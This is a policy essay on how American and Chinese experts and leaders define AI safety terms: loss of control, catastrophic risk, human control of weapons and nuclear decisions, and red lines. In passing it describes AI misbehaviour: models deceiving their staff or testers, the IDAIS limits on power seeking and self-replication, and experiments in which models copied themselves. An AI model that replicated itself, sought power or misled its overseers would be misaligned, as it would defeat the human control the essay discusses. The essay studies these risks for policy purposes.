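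When applied to AI, neither the overall control test nor the effective control test identifies the moment when people can no longer stop the machine. A company trains and equips its model and organises the work the model does, so under the overall control test it would almost never lose control, even of a model that was deceiving its staff. Under the effective control test, it would lose control many times a day, because an AI agent chooses many of its own steps without a person ordering each one.

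The tests are more useful for deciding who is to blame after an incident. Suppose a country's AI-enabled weapon attacked a ship without orders. The government could argue that it was not responsible under the effective control test, but it would have to answer for the attack under the overall control test because it had built the weapon and planned the mission. Li doesn't choose between the tests. American officials would want to know which one Beijing preferred before they discussed a military accident in terms of "control".

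### Catastrophic and existential risk

The American team tried to make "catastrophic risk" measurable. In the Brookings glossary, it is the risk of an event that would do at least one of the following:

- permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population;
- make at least 50 per cent of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, though not necessarily for good.

The definition of "existential risk" uses the same percentages but applies them to the whole world. Brookings cites a book on American defence planning in the 1960s, when the Pentagon used similar figures to estimate how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union from a nuclear attack.

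Thresholds chosen for nuclear war work badly for AI. Twenty per cent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States and 280 million in China. An engineered disease that killed a million Americans would not qualify, unless it also left many millions of survivors with lasting injuries or shut down half the country. But a cyberattack that cut off half a country's infrastructure for an afternoon might qualify without killing anyone, because damage to infrastructure doesn't have to last to count.

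The American glossary's definition of "existential" is also surprising, because philosophers mostly use the word for human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. By the glossary's figures, an event that permanently harmed a fifth of humanity would count, even if civilisation recovered. A Chinese expert who had learned the term from Western books would need the glossary to know that this American team set a lower threshold.

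The passages of Framework 2.0 that Li quotes have no such thresholds. TC260 writes of risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity" and of threats to global and regional peace. "Survival" suggests extinction, but an event could set back humanity's "development" while doing far less harm. This wording leaves a Chinese official room to decide case by case what is serious enough, whereas an American who followed the glossary would calculate whether an event met its thresholds.

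The vocabulary itself has also drawn some suspicion. In *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is AI's greatest risk?", 2025), Dong Ting argues that uncertainty about AI has turned risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". In her view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

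Her point is good, but it applies equally to the phrase she gives as China's own, "AI safety is a global public good". If safety is a public good, the companies that know most about it are under pressure to share what they know, and most of those companies are American. Her criticism of "existential risk" is important because she is on the Chinese glossary team, which had discussed the term with the Americans in Munich, and she still thought it reflected an American interest.

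Neither the American percentages nor the general Chinese wording would help governments much in deciding when to act under an agreement. A list of specific events, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or the failure of a national power grid, would be easier to apply and would have fewer of these unwanted associations.

### "Strategic stability"

The glossaries have had little visible effect on the leaders' language. Brookings defines "strategic stability" as a condition, never permanent, in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other first. Nuclear weapons specialists have used the phrase in roughly this way for decades.

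Chinese scholars also use "strategic stability" (战略稳定, *zhanlüe wending*) as a technical term. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) divide it into crisis stability, in which neither side is tempted to strike first in a crisis, and arms race stability, in which neither feels driven to build more weapons. They argue that American military AI endangers both by making a pre-emptive nuclear strike more tempting and military forces less transparent. An American expert could dispute that conclusion but would recognise the concepts.

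After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments adopted the phrase, announcing a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu compared the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and found that each government meant something different by it.

The White House concentrated on practical gains, including aircraft orders, farm exports and new boards to handle trade and investment disputes. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave the phrase a political meaning. He associated it with keeping competition within proper limits, respecting China's "core interests" and path of development, and upholding the three joint communiqués on which relations between the two countries rest. Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the relationship, but the White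 House fact sheet didn't mention it.

The American glossary defines "strategic stability" in terms of the incentive to use force, so an official who looked it up might have concluded that the two presidents had agreed to reduce the risk of war. According to Liu, however, Beijing wanted to change the vocabulary of the whole relationship so that Washington would stop defining it mainly as strategic competition.

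Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". It let both leaders claim success, but it could lead to a dispute later. If the United States sold weapons to Taiwan, China could accuse it of breaking a commitment to strategic stability, and American officials could honestly reply that they had never made one.

The same could happen to AI safety terms. Once a leader uses "loss of control" in a summit statement, the officials who explain the statement will give the phrase whatever meaning suits their government, and a definition by unofficial experts can't prevent that. But negotiators can learn early from such a definition that the phrase needs clarifying language around it.

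### The nuclear glossaries and what they led to

Xiao said at the Brookings event that a glossary of nuclear terms had encouraged the Track 2 teams to try writing one for AI. The five recognised nuclear powers had published that glossary after ten years of difficult discussions.

The US National Academies and a Chinese group of arms control scientists had earlier produced a bilingual nuclear security glossary of about 1,000 terms, which the Americans presented on 20 November 2008. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) gave some of the questions behind it, such as what "nuclear deterrence" means and what counts as a nuclear explosion. According to the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), the work drew on 20 years of discussions between the two groups.

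The nuclear glossary used a more demanding method than the AI glossaries. The National Academies planned for the two committees to agree on the terms and on the translations of the definitions. They intended to define only about 100 of the 1,000 terms and translate the rest, which made agreement more practical. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency paid for the project, so at least one government wanted the result.

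The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) is a careful text, but the cover of its Chinese edition translates "nuclear security" as *he anquan* (核安全), which could equally mean "nuclear safety".

The best evidence that the glossary mattered is that, according to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary by the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The five governments delivered theirs to the 2015 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Xiao gave the date as 2022, so she may have been thinking of a later edition. In either case, the scientists' work came before the official text.

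The National Academies were describing their own project, however, and may overstate its influence. None of these accounts mentions a negotiation in which a definition from either glossary settled a disagreement. The precedent shows only that an official glossary can follow an unofficial one. That took about seven years, in a field where the basic technology was already decades old.

Agreeing on definitions is harder for AI. R. David Edelman of MIT, who takes part in the Track 2 dialogue, pointed out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that AI is largely a private invention and that no state has a monopoly on it. Even if officials agreed on a definition of loss of control, companies could ignore it in their own incident reports. AI also changes quickly enough to make definitions obsolete. Brookings expects its definitions to need more work as AI evolves, but a government will find it harder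 to revise one it has signed.

Some supporters claim much more for the AI glossaries. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, said at the January 2025 event that the progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". The timing makes this possible, since the glossaries appeared three months before Biden and Xi made their statement in Peru. But Kahl, who attended the talks, described the glossary and the experts' agreement on nuclear decisions as separate results. Forrest also called the glossary common, when there were in fact parallel glossaries.

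In the Brookings discussion, Hass called the official AI talks of May 2024 "shambolic" and blamed poor preparation that left the two governments with different expectations of the agenda. Confusion over words was not the main problem here either, and a shared glossary would not have settled whether the delegations were there to discuss runaway AI or export controls.

The exchange may have been more valuable for what each team learned about the other. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said that in the early rounds the two teams exchanged memos on how AI systems can fail. An arms race is more dangerous if each side thinks the other doesn't understand the technology's flaws, because each then has a reason to skip its own safeguards to keep up. Meserole thought the memos helped the experts answer that argument at home, even though the teams had not agreed on a single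 definition.

Edelman made a similarly practical case for Track 2. He said officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, and that they can deny any connection with an idea that turns out badly. An official preparing for talks on *shikong* could read both entries in a few minutes and would know to ask who had lost control of what.

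## Human control of weapons, nuclear decisions and AI

Diplomats were debating human control of weapons that choose their own targets years before AI safety became a subject for summits, and some of today's vocabulary comes from those talks. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the most specific promise about AI that American and Chinese leaders have made together. The phrases both governments used in 2026 cover more than that decision but are much less precise.

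### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" (*you yiyi de renlei kongzhi*, 有意义的人类控制) in 2013. It wanted governments to say how much human involvement an attack requires, and it chose "meaningful" to rule out cases where a person presses a button whenever a computer recommends it. Delegates took up the phrase in Geneva, where members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting especially cruel or indiscriminate arms, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014.

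In the American half of the Track 2 glossary, Brookings gives the phrase three components:

1. The people operating the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about using it.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Good design, testing and training let them control the weapon effectively.

Brookings took these from a primer by two Americans, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, and Horowitz later ran the office that updated it. Neither version contains the phrase.

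None of the three components specifies when the human must decide. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search an area of desert for tanks, knowing there are no civilians nearby. Forty minutes later, the drone finds a tank and attacks it without further human approval. The officer made an informed decision, had good reason to think the attack lawful and knew how the weapon worked, so he could claim meaningful human control.

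He could not claim it under the Chinese entry, because the drone would need a person's approval before striking. Tsinghua CISS calls the phrase a concept from scholars' papers and offers its own understanding, in which people confirm the weapon's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. But it doesn't specify what the person confirming must know, so an exhausted officer who approved forty targets an hour from blurred images would satisfy the Chinese entry and probably fail the American one.

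### Judgment in American policy

The Pentagon sets out its wording in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive, as quoted by Brookings, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but some types need approval from senior officials.

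"Control" suggests that someone can direct the weapon while it is operating. Judgment can come earlier, when a commander decides where to send a weapon and how long to leave it running. A warship's automatic gun shows why the Pentagon might prefer the word "judgment". Incoming missiles leave a crew only seconds to react, so the captain decides when to switch the gun to automatic, and it then fires without anyone approving each shot. The captain has exercised judgment, but it is harder to argue that he controlled each shot.

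American officials have told the Geneva talks that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and need not involve manual control. This is sensible for a ship's gun, but it also lets the Pentagon decide what is "appropriate", so it is very hard for another government to show that the United States has broken its own rule.

Even experts who favour limits use "control" and "judgment" loosely. In 2024 Brookings reported that the American and Chinese teams had agreed on "appropriate human oversight or control" of AI-enabled weapons. Later in the article it advised the two governments to discuss "appropriate levels of human oversight and judgment", which is close to the Pentagon's wording. A Chinese diplomat comparing the passages might wonder whether the Americans had retreated from "control", though they may only have been varying their language.

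The requirement for human judgment is also fairly easy to change, because it is departmental policy. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgment as the armed forces adopt AI, and that Congress has passed neither. In September, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The plan doesn't conflict with the directive, but it gives officers more reason to interpret "appropriate" loosely.

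### China's five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

China submitted a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons to the Geneva talks in 2022. It proposed that countries prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. On its face, this is a bigger concession than the American directive, because China was offering to support a ban. The scope of that ban depends on the definition of "unacceptable", which lists five features in Tsinghua CISS's English version.

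The table below applies them to a variation on the drone described earlier. An operator chooses an area and launches the drone, which then cuts its radio link to avoid jamming, circles for up to an hour and attacks any vehicle that its software recognises as a tank.

| Feature | Meaning in the Chinese glossary | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough to cause death | Yes |
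| Full autonomy | Nobody intervenes or exercises control during the entire mission | Yes, unless the mission includes the launch |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can stop it once it is active | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and gains functions beyond human prediction | No, its software stays the same |

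The drone has three of the five features. If China's ban covers only weapons with all five, it would not cover the drone, and the manufacturer could reduce the count to two by adding a recall signal. The ban would apply only to a weapon that killed anyone it encountered, could not be stopped, and evolved in ways its makers had not foreseen. Few commanders would want such a weapon near their own troops, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so a ban this narrow would require China to give up almost nothing.

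According to Tsinghua CISS, unacceptable weapons "should meet, but not be limited to" the five features. This wording does not make fully clear whether a weapon needs all five. "Should meet" suggests that it does. "Not be limited to" might mean that a weapon needs further features, which would narrow the class even more, or only that the list is unfinished and diplomats could add other kinds of weapon later.

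The proposal is best read as calling a weapon unacceptable only if it has all five features. Treating one feature as enough would make every lethal autonomous weapon unacceptable, which would contradict China's statement in the same proposal that some highly autonomous weapons are acceptable. China also warns that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. A treaty based on the proposal should still replace "should meet, but not be limited to" with an explicit "all" or "any".

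The sample drone isn't "acceptable" either, so it belongs to neither class. Tsinghua CISS explains that an acceptable weapon must always remain under human control and allow people to intervene at any time, which is impossible once the drone has cut its radio link. If China applied this standard strictly to everything outside its ban, it would be less permissive than the Pentagon, whose directive could allow the drone if the commander had exercised enough judgment before launch. Without rules for the weapons in between, China can support a ban and still develop nearly any autonomous weapon its armed forces are likely to want.

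### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary included the same commitment in very similar wording. Both leaders also called for prudence and responsibility in developing military AI, but did not specify what that would involve.

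The Track 2 teams had reached a slightly stronger version by the spring of that year. According to Brookings, that version said humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and also "be responsible for" it. The White House sentence does not include responsibility.

The statement probably succeeded partly because it was narrow. The Biden administration had already made a broader promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. A declaration from a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 used similar language, and the United States endorsed it but China did not. China may have objected to something else in the declaration, which covered much more than nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi accepted a statement that covered only the decision to use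 them.

That sentence also required neither leader to give up anything he was likely to want to keep. No president gains from letting a computer start a nuclear war, and the promise applies equally to large and small arsenals, without limiting how many warheads a country can build. The absence of a limit is important to Beijing. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

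Both governments can also recognise an order to use nuclear weapons, because it is a specific act that only a few people are entitled to perform. By contrast, they might disagree for years about whether a chatbot is "controllable".

### What the nuclear statement leaves out

A human can make the decision and still depend on machines for everything he knows about it. In a hypothetical case, an early-warning system that uses AI to interpret satellite and radar data reports an incoming attack, and the president has perhaps ten minutes to respond. Another AI system works out which targets he could strike and ranks the options. He chooses the top-ranked option and gives the order.

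The president in this example has kept the 2024 Lima promise even if the warning was false, since the Lima statement covers neither the warning nor the targeting. He would have more trouble meeting the Brookings definition of meaningful human control, because he did not have enough reliable information about the situation. The wording of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also applies, because interpreting the warning informs his decision.

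The statement also has no means of verification. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not whether an officer or a program evaluates the warnings that reach a national leader. To find out, inspectors would have to examine some of the most secret computer systems in either country, and neither government is likely to let them. The statement is therefore a declaration of intent, though officials in either government who oppose automating part of the nuclear system can still cite what the leaders agreed.

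The Trump administration does not appear to have repeated the sentence in the same form. Its nearest equivalent came on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This wording covers a nuclear strike, but it does not require human control, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

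Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Neither commitment mentions AI. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) traces the wording on nuclear war to a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022. Croucher is scathing about its effect, noting that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after they did so and began hinting at nuclear use.

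The history of that sentence suggests that the Lima statement could also last. Short wording about nuclear weapons can survive four decades and several changes of government if leaders keep repeating it, although repeating it does not make them act on it.

### Human control and human involvement in 2026

The Global Times (2026) report of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's call for AI that "always remains under human control" but does not mention the agreement on military operations that Bessent described the next day. The accounts are compatible, but an American who read only Bessent's would have a different idea of what the presidents discussed than a Chinese official who read only the Global Times.

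| Wording | Who is in control or involved? | Over what? | At which moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024: "human control" | Humans; in practice, national leaders | The decision to use nuclear weapons | When someone decides on nuclear use |
| Xi, 2026: "always remains under human control" | Humans, otherwise unspecified | AI in general | Always |
| Bessent, 2026: humans "always be involved" | Any human | "Any military decisions" that AI makes | During each decision |
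| Bessent, 2026: "a human being involved" | Any human | A major military operation | At launch |
| Directive 3000.09: "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commanders and operators | The use of force | Whenever the Pentagon considers appropriate |

Xi's wording is the broadest. It can apply to a weapon, a model that copies itself out of a laboratory or a commercial chatbot. Like *kekong*, it does not specify whether the humans are the machine's operators or the state. The wording also predates the 2026 summits. Tsinghua CISS used almost the same phrase in its 2024 glossary entry on trustworthy AI, alongside privacy, fairness and explainability.

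Bessent changed his threshold for requiring human involvement during one interview. The first version covered "any military decisions", which would prevent an autonomous drone from choosing its own target and require the United States to give up much of what Directive 3000.09 allows. He then narrowed the restriction on autonomy to "major military actions" and finally to the launch of a major operation. The narrower version is much easier to reconcile with Hegseth's plans.

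Suppose a general approves an attack by 500 drones, which then find and strike their targets without further human approval. The attack satisfies the narrow version of Bessent's rule because a human was involved in launching it. It fails both the broad version and the Chinese glossary's test for meaningful human control, because nobody confirmed the individual targets. Xi could use his own phrase to defend or condemn the attack, depending on whether he thought the general's order kept the drones "always" under human control.

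Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The word "major," for example, needs explaining because Bessent did not say whether it refers to scale or consequences. A single missile fired at a ship might start a war, while a large bombing campaign against a weak opponent might carry little risk of escalation.

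According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition", and he separated the agreement from the AI race, in which he said the United States "must stay ahead". That distinction is reasonable, because a rule against fully automated attacks restrains both armed forces. But he also called Chinese AI models dangerous in the same interview, and the US government had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips four days earlier, so a Chinese official could accept the rule and still doubt US motives for proposing it.

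### Declarations on military AI

The United States and China both endorsed a general call to action at the first summit on the responsible use of military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023. Both have since backed away from international declarations on the subject. The United States also published its own political declaration at the summit, which dozens of countries have joined, but not China.

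The United States signed in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither signed the closing declaration, and only about a third of the countries attending did. The American change of position is more striking than China's because the Biden administration had made such declarations a central part of its policy. Because neither country signed the latest text, its wording is a poor source of shared vocabulary.

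### Two UN votes in 2025

American votes at the United Nations have changed in a similar way. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's committee on disarmament approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States voted against it, after supporting the first such resolution a year earlier under Biden.

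The committee approved a more specific resolution on the same day, and the United States and Russia opposed that one too. Mexico had proposed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. It demands that countries maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The full General Assembly adopted it on 1 December.

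The final vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states among the countries that voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China did not vote against the resolution, but this does not show that it voted in favor, since a country can also abstain or be absent.

The United States could oppose the resolution without rejecting what Biden endorsed in Lima, because the resolution is broader. Biden and Xi's sentence covers one decision, while the resolution also covers the systems around it, including the communications that inform leaders and carry their orders. This wider scope would fill part of the gap in the Lima statement, but it would also give other countries grounds to question how nuclear powers run their most sensitive equipment.

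Disarmament may have been another obstacle. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and it demands human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Governments that rely on a nuclear deterrent usually resist such language. Britain and France voted no even though they and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The vote therefore suggests that the nuclear powers will accept this principle more readily when they draft the wording themselves. It is poor evidence that Washington wants machines to make nuclear decisions.

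The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so even a unanimous vote would have left the nuclear powers to decide the details.

### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

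At the Geneva talks on 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They meant it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

A conference to review the CCW had to decide in November what to do with it. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an agreement, so the conference settled on "develop". Agreeing to develop a text does not commit a government to a binding result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States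 and Russia had weakened the agreement.

The decision came on 21 November, two days after the meeting in Shenzhen and one day after Bessent's interview. An American official could, without contradiction, support human involvement in major operations and oppose a treaty requiring it. But the timing suggests that Washington sees this involvement as a promise between leaders and does not want it to become a legal duty.

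The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The CCW works by consensus, so a few reluctant countries have great influence over the wording. The General Assembly votes by majority, and the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports far more support there than any binding text has attracted from the leading military powers.

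Julien Thoni, who presided over the conference, told reporters that the next two years' work under the mandate would clarify which weapons countries can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can regulate, according to Yeni Şafak. China proposed the same division in 2022. RTS did not name China among the opponents of binding rules, and Beijing could easily accept a ban limited to weapons with all five features China listed. Weapons like the drone that cuts its radio link will be harder to negotiate. China's paper places them in neither class, and the Pentagon's directive leaves them to a commander's judgment.

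## Red lines, bottom lines and graded responses

Diplomats call a ban that holds in all circumstances a red line (*hongxian*, 红线). Chinese and Western scientists have proposed red lines for AI in general, not just for weapons. The phrase translates easily, but it already had different political histories in China and the United States, so officials in the two countries expect different things from it.

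### What a red line means in each capital

In Chinese domestic policy, a red line is usually a limit that the central government sets and lower officials must not cross. The best-known one requires China to keep at least 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland, about 120 million hectares, and each province is responsible for its share. If a province lets developers build over too much of its farmland, Beijing can measure the shortfall.

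In foreign policy, Chinese leaders use "red line" to warn other countries. Xi told Biden in 2022 that Taiwan was the first red line in US-China relations. When they met in Lima in November 2024 and agreed on human control of nuclear decisions, Xi listed four: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. The last complicates proposals for AI red lines. Chinese officials regard American chip controls as an attack on China's development, so they might say that an American proposal to forbid some kinds of AI development crosses a red line.

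In Washington, the phrase "red line" recalls Syria. President Barack Obama said in 2012 that the use of chemical weapons there would be a red line for the United States. A year later the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin gas. Obama asked Congress to approve air strikes, then accepted a Russian plan for Syria to surrender its stockpile instead. His defenders say the plan removed more weapons than bombing would have, while critics say he taught America's enemies to ignore its threats. Americans who hear of a new red line now tend to ask whether anyone will enforce it.

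The two countries differ in emphasis, since China also threatens force over Taiwan. Still, a Chinese regulator would probably ask which authority set an AI red line and who must report on it, while an American would ask what happens to a country that crosses it.

### Bottom lines

A bottom line (*dixian*, 底线) is a minimum that must be met. A red line for AI might forbid any model that can copy itself, while a bottom line might require every model to have a working off switch. A company could respect the red line without meeting the bottom line.

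Chinese usage doesn't strictly separate red lines from bottom lines. The farmland "red line", for example, is a minimum. Xi's phrase "bottom-line thinking" (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维) also means planning for the worst case. In English, "the bottom line" can be a company's profit or a negotiator's final offer, so an American could mistake a Chinese bottom line for a bargaining position.

Official Chinese texts on AI use the term "bottom line". According to Tsinghua CISS, the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 emphasised maintaining the AI safety "bottom line" and called for cooperation against terrorists and extremists who abuse AI. State media use the term more loosely. Chen and Gu (2026) wrote in a Global Times article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, that China was working to make "the bottom line of security clearly visible". Neither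 phrase defines the minimum that a company must meet.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who serves neither government, is the most prominent official to apply "red lines" to AI. He named them as one of four priorities, with safety, capacity and transparency, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to IISD, which reports on UN meetings. Trump prefers "guardrails". The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Xi had already used the word in Lima, where he called his four red lines the most important guardrails of the relationship.

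### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the signatories of the meeting's statement included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua.

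IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five limits, which the scientists called a "non-exhaustive list".

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | What a tester would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | What counts as approval, and as assistance |
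| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | "Unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Help people "substantially" in designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical arms | "Substantially", and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | "Serious" |
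| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it would or could cross the other lines | "Consistently" |

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, and a laboratory can discover such an ability before it harms anyone. The limit on power seeking concerns what a system does, so a regulator may learn of a breach only afterwards. The limit on deception also protects the tests for the other limits, because a model that can mislead its testers may pass those tests.

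The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Companies would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their country's rules strict enough. Losing that access is the kind of penalty an American audience looks for, but the US government rejects global governance of AI. After years of export controls, a Chinese official could also see the audit as another way to exclude Chinese products.

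On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials. Expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting commits officials to little, though a Chinese official would probably have been more careful if the phrase "red lines" were unwelcome.

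Zeng, Guan and colleagues, Chinese supporters of red lines, also criticized the list. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, they called it "somewhat ad hoc" because the scientists had not explained why these five dangers belonged together or how to decide on a sixth. They proposed starting from the harm and rating it by how many people it affects, how badly, and how long recovery would take. This would help in choosing red lines, but testers would still need a definition of "unduly".

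Later meetings in the series moved towards duties for developers and governments. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the 2024 Venice meeting, states that developers must demonstrate to authorities in their own country that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. By 2026 the scientists were more worried about criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The London signatories mentioned loss of control as one of the broader challenges to come.

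### The Global Call and its deadline

A much larger group took up the phrase in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust means of enforcement.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua are among the Chinese signatories, along with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The signatories from American companies include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton.

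So broad a list was possible partly because signing committed nobody to a particular limit. The organisers offer examples but state that the campaign does not endorse any of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples fall into two groups:

- **Uses**, or what people may do with AI: nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans, harm to children and large-scale manipulation.
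- **Behaviours**, or what a system may be capable of: serious cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, replicating itself, and continuing to run after people have lost control of it.

The first group contains the harder subjects for Beijing and Washington. The organisers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a 2021 recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. China was one of them, but its police continued to use surveillance cameras. The United States was not a member at the time. In July 2026, the digital rights group GPD (2026) still saw a need to ask governments to commit to red lines on biometric surveillance and predictive policing.

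By late November 2026, as far as their public statements show, governments had not reached the kind of agreement the Global Call demanded. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February, and that the Geneva dialogue in July would produce a defined set. The progress they report consists mostly of six workshops in five countries. They list the governments of Britain, Brazil, India and Japan among the participants, but only researchers from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

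The organisers had already allowed for a more modest result than the finished agreement the signatories had asked for. They suggested that by the end of 2026, either the General Assembly could begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries could announce talks on a treaty.

The same six dangers came up in every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But people who attend a workshop on red lines have probably read the same reports, so this overlap is better evidence of agreement among specialists than among governments.

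### From a sentence to a test

Two groups of Chinese researchers have reached different conclusions about whether models have crossed the Beijing limit on self-replication, even though it looks like the easiest of the Beijing limits to measure, because a copy of a model either exists or does not.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models had already copied themselves. They gave each model the software tools to operate a computer and told it to make a copy of itself. Meta's Llama model produced a separate, working copy in 50 per cent of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in 90 per cent. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. An accompanying test report found that no model had crossed any of the framework's red lines, though a few reasoning models had reached a warning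 level for self-replication.

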